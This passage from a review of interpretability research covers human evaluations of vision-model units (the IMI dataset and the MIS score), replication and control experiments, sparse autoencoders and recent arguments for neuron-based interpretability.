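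The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best units were about equally clear in every model, and the models differed mainly in how unclear their worst units were. In the models with the widest spread, a separate group of units scored just above 0.5, where the pictures give almost no help. Colin and colleagues accept that the MIS correlates with human results, but they link these unclear units to superposition and doubt that scores for single units allow a fair comparison of models.

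More accurate models tended to have a lower average MIS, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 between it and ImageNet accuracy. The human data on nine models had shown no relation between accuracy and interpretability when people saw natural exemplars. The two results are compatible, because a moderate trend is easy to miss among nine models. However, the larger comparison relies entirely on the MIS, whose ranking of models was checked against human responses for only those nine.

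Deeper and wider layers also scored higher, but the main published correlations are for averages over groups of layers, and those for individual layers are much weaker. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and MIS is 0.94 across five group averages but only 0.26 across individual layers. For depth, it falls from 0.85 to about 0.4. The authors take the result for width as a hint that widening layers might make a model more interpretable. It is only a hint, because the correlation across individual layers is weak and other properties of layers vary alongside width.

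They also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to color. The average MIS jumped to around 0.93 in the first epoch, with most of the increase in the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy rose. The team suggests that the network first learns simple detectors for colors and shapes, which people understand easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The example images for units whose scores dropped sharply fit this explanation, but the team did not test it further.

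Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. These small networks represent a layer's activations with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In one GoogLeNet layer, where the original units already averaged 0.912, two kinds of autoencoder did not systematically improve the average. In a less interpretable ResNet-50 layer, an autoencoder with ten times as many features as the layer had units raised the average from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. Autoencoders may help mainly where the original units are hard to interpret, but two layers are too few to establish this, and the team did not have people judge the new features.

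### Using the score as a training target

The last step in the original plan for IMI was to train models to be more interpretable. A brief search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a model or a new measure on IMI or the MIS.

Training a network to improve its MIS is difficult partly for a technical reason. Training adjusts a network in small steps, which requires calculating how each step would change the score. The MIS depends on which photographs are at the top and bottom of a ranking, and this list changes abruptly. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that future work develop a smooth approximation of the score that could be used in training.

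They also warn against relying on the result, because researchers who optimize for a measure that never fully matches human judgment may get models that score very well but remain hard for people to understand. Trusting such a model because of its score is, in their view, a safety risk.

The MIS uses only the photographs that activate a unit most and least, so training a network to raise its MIS could make those photographs look alike without making the unit's response to other images any easier to interpret. Training could also exploit pictures that DreamSim rates as similar but people do not. The correlation of 0.80 does not rule out either problem, because it comes from networks that were not trained to score well. Even without such training, the ResNet-50 had a higher MIS after its first epoch, when it was still a poor classifier, than at the end of its training.

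## Repeat and control experiments by other researchers

Researchers have judged the MIS by its agreement with IMI's human scores, so the reliability of those scores matters. Two studies led by Julien Colin, of Brown University and the research institute ELLIS Alicante, test them most directly. One repeated part of the experiment with new participants, and the other replaced the most informative pictures to see how well people performed without them.

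### The same units with new participants

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues started from 80 of IMI's ResNet-50 units and recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace for research studies. Participants chose correctly in 78.8% of trials (± 1.5), compared with 83.0% (± 2.0) in the original experiment, a figure the team read off a graph. They conclude that they reproduced the earlier result.

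The two scores are close, but their ranges do not overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The team's method for finding directions needs activations that are never negative, so they replaced each unit in a convolutional layer with its counterpart in the normalization layer that follows. They also took their pictures from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The strongly activating references came from the top 150 of these, or 0.3%, while IMI's came from less than the top 0.02% of the training photographs. People do worse in IMI when the query images are less extreme, so a slightly lower score is not surprising.

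The repeat experiment covers only the average score. Colin and colleagues do not report whether the units that scored well in IMI scored well again, which would matter most to someone using individual scores as labels.

### Learned directions against single units

The main aim of the study was to compare units with directions from dictionary learning. For each unit, the team took the 300 photographs that activated it most and recorded how every unit in the same layer responded to them. This gives a table A with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates the table as a product,

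A ≈ Z Dᵀ,

in which neither Z nor D has negative entries. Each column of D is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of the layer's units, and each row of Z lists how much of every direction an image contains. The team computed ten directions per unit and kept the one that was most often the strongest across the 300 images. Other participants then did the picture-matching task for that direction instead of the unit.

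The study recruited 481 people across three experiments, and 392 of them completed it and passed the checks. The third experiment used VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, image categories matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, image categories matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions were clearer than single units in all three comparisons, and each difference was statistically significant. In both networks, directions were clearer in deeper layers, while single units showed no reliable trend with depth. The team also checked whether the networks use these directions, and found that class scores were at least as sensitive to changes in the directions as to changes in the units.

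The comparison somewhat favors the directions. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its replacement may be a direction for cats alone, which people will find easier to understand but which leaves the response to cars unexplained. The experiments therefore show that a clearer direction usually exists close to a unit, but they don't test whether a full set of directions would describe a layer more clearly than its units do. Colin and colleagues leave that test, which would use a dictionary for the whole layer, to future work.

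The team also found that the comparison between models depended on whether people judged units or directions. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly when people judged units, but ResNet-50 scored higher when they judged directions. (VGG16 scores slightly higher on the MIS, which rates units.) The team measured how concentrated each direction was, on a scale from 0 for an even spread over all the units in a layer to 1 for a single unit. ResNet-50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45. They interpret this as more superposition in ResNet-50, which would make its units look less interpretable than the features it has learned. Rankings based on units may therefore be misleading, but the team tested only two networks, so the results don't show how the other models in IMI would rank.

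### The category shortcut

The second and third experiments matched image categories to try to close a loophole. In one trial from the first experiment, participants could easily tell from the weakly activating references that the unit did not detect monkeys. They could then correctly reject the query image with a monkey in it without knowing what the strongly activating images had in common. A unit that detects fish scales has a similar problem, because its strongest images show fish and its weakest may show dogs, so participants can solve the trial just by telling the animals apart.

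To prevent this, the team looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 images that activated the unit least for nine with the same labels. When they found too few, they broadened the categories using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, in up to four rounds. This worked for all but one unit, which they dropped.

Matching lowered the score for ResNet-50's units by only 2.6 points, and the score for directions rose slightly. Either few people had used the shortcut or the matching left much of it in place. The authors checked the trials by hand and report "only partial success", which favors the second explanation. Broad categories may be part of the reason, because if the search ends at "animal", the fish can still be paired with the dogs.

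### How well people do without the key pictures

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* includes a more direct test. In trials for two of IMI's models, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000. These images show little or nothing about what the unit detects, so they expected participants' accuracy to fall to 50%.

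People still chose correctly in 60.0% of 2,480 trials for ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and in 53.6% of 1,840 trials for ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9). The weakly activating references were still on the screen and probably account for most of the accuracy above chance, since they can be enough to rule out one query image.

Colin and colleagues argue that researchers cannot rank models by raw scores because the two models' baselines differ. In IMI, ResNet-50 scores 83% and ViT-B/32 scores 80%. After they subtract each model's baseline, the order reverses, with ResNet-50 at 23 points and ViT-B/32 at about 27 (26.4 from the rounded figures).

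But a model with a higher baseline also has less room above it. Suppose people can solve a share b of the trials without the key pictures, by elimination or luck, and solve a share u of the remaining trials because they understand the unit. Then

score = b + (1 − b) · u, and so u = (score − b) / (1 − b).

The two networks have nearly the same u, 57.5% for ResNet-50 (0.23 / 0.40) and 56.9% for ViT-B/32 (0.264 / 0.464). This second calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes a simple model of how people solve trials.

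The reversal is also statistically weak. The subtracted scores differ by 3.4 points, with a standard error of about two points if both original scores are as precise as ResNet-50's. The baselines differ much more clearly, by 6.4 points with a standard error of 1.5. So a difference of a few points between two models' raw scores may come from how easy their trials are to solve by elimination. Nobody has measured this baseline for IMI's other seven models.

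There is a case for leaving the scores unadjusted if they are meant to measure how well people predict a unit's response. In their paper on the MIS, Zimmermann and colleagues treat elimination as one of two ways to solve a trial. The weakly activating references are part of the explanation, and someone who has noticed that a unit responds weakly to man-made objects knows something about it. The case is weaker if the scores are used to claim that people know what the unit detects, because elimination doesn't require that knowledge.

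### Clicking and describing instead of choosing

Colin and colleagues propose two tasks in which participants cannot reach the answer by ruling out a wrong option. Participants see a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each photograph. In one task, they click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence.

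A click earns more the hotter the heatmap is at that point. Let p be the share of pixels no hotter than the one clicked, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. For clicks on above-average pixels, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m).

A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, however much of the picture the feature covers. If 70% of a picture is cooler than average, a click on a pixel hotter than 94% of the others scores 0.9.

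Descriptions get two scores. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with a CLIP model, between a description and crops of the images that activate the feature most strongly. Chance plausibility is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The team applied both tasks to six vision transformers and analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. All the features came from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's last layer. The table gives medians.

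| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, which is the same size, on every measure. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although it came last in clicking and agreement.

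ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 when the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method. People might do well on the clicking task by always clicking on the main object. A similar shortcut, always choosing the copy with the main object visible, gave 63% correct in the 2021 experiment with covered patches. The paper describes no control with uninformative references for the clicking task.

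IMI has about 30 answers for each unit, while the new study covers between 545 and 1,305 features per model with only a few answers each. The team chose this design after a pilot on 80 units of DINOv2, in which the model's average depended more on the number of units tested than on the number of answers per unit. The design is good for comparing models, but it doesn't give a dependable score for any single feature, so the new study could not replace IMI as a source of labels.

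### Interpretability and performance

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, dividing a scene into labelled regions, and identifying which parts of an image belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent. The MIS, in contrast, tends to be lower for more accurate models, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 across 835 models.

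The two findings differ less than they appear to. Across the six transformers, ImageNet accuracy correlated at −0.48 with clicking, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement. These correlations are about as large as the MIS result and in the same direction. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate trend. The authors acknowledge this limited statistical power. Their data are compatible with both independence and the MIS result, and neither study suggests that better classifiers are easier to understand.

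### Responses to ordinary images

All these picture tasks explain a unit with the images that activate it most, and the easy version of IMI's task also tests people on such images. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize a similar practice in studies of written descriptions, where people judge whether a description fits the images that activate a unit most. (The paper is probably an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, which uses the same two techniques to cut costs.) Such a test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating images that the description fits. For the feather unit, "animals" would get an excellent score because it fits nearly all the top images, even though most animals don't activate the unit.

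Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the thing described, over the whole ImageNet validation set. They tested five automatic description methods on 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of the transformer ViT-B/16. The best method averaged a correlation of 0.21 for ResNet-50 and 0.24 for ViT-B/16. A correlation of 0.2 means the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation.

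Some of this is due to the method rather than the units, because workers mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial run and a single phrase is a crude summary of a graded response. Descriptions that combined several concepts gave higher correlations in automated tests, but still only around 0.3.

The paper mentions IMI's 2023 study as related work and notes that it used no written descriptions, so the criticism about measuring only recall doesn't fully apply to it. IMI participants have to distinguish strongly activating images from weakly activating ones, which requires more than checking whether a description fits. The wider concern still applies, and IMI's harder trials support it, since accuracy fell sharply when the query images were less extreme.

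### Whether units are the right thing to score

IMI's scores are most useful if single units are meaningful parts of a network. Zimmermann and colleagues defended this assumption by pointing to people's better-than-chance accuracy, but added that this accuracy does not rule out other ways of storing features. The control experiment weakens the argument further, because people also beat chance with references that revealed almost nothing about what activates the unit. They do score much higher with the real references, but a unit that mixes two features could also produce that result if its nine strongest images happen to show only one of them.

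Colin and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence for learned directions among experiments with people and vision models. Sparse autoencoders had more mixed results on the MIS, with a clear gain in one layer and none in another.

In late 2026 several researchers argued for going back to single neurons. One was Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, a co-author of *Zoom In*, which had made the unit for cat faces and car fronts well known. In an October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata contends that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1, and blames flaws in the network's architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. Cammarata reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret at first, and that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture,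 with the same model size and training data.

Cammarata's essay concerns IMI directly, because InceptionV1 is another name for GoogLeNet. The essay is hard to reconcile with IMI's scores, since no newer model scored higher than GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet's later layers scored no worse than its early ones. One possible reason is that picture matching is too easy to reveal the problem Cammarata describes. People can score well on a unit with several unrelated meanings, as long as the extreme images are easy to tell apart. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and running IMI's task on the network before and after the changes would be a fair test of it.

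The rest of the recent case for neurons comes from language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship program, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to mix unrelated topics, but its output is the same each time. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. IMI has no information about what units contribute to a model's output, since its participants see only what activates a unit. The paper does not address whether units in vision models have similarly consistent outputs.

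Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that language-model neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one model, they kept only the most active 8% or so of the relevant neurons for each piece of text, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them, and even the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons.

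These percentages are also relevant to the choice of test images. If a model needs between 8% and 21.5% of its neurons at a time, the average neuron matters in that share of cases, and many of its activations in those cases are only moderately strong. If vision models behave similarly, many of the activations that matter would fall in the range of IMI's harder trials, at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where people's predictions were much less accurate.
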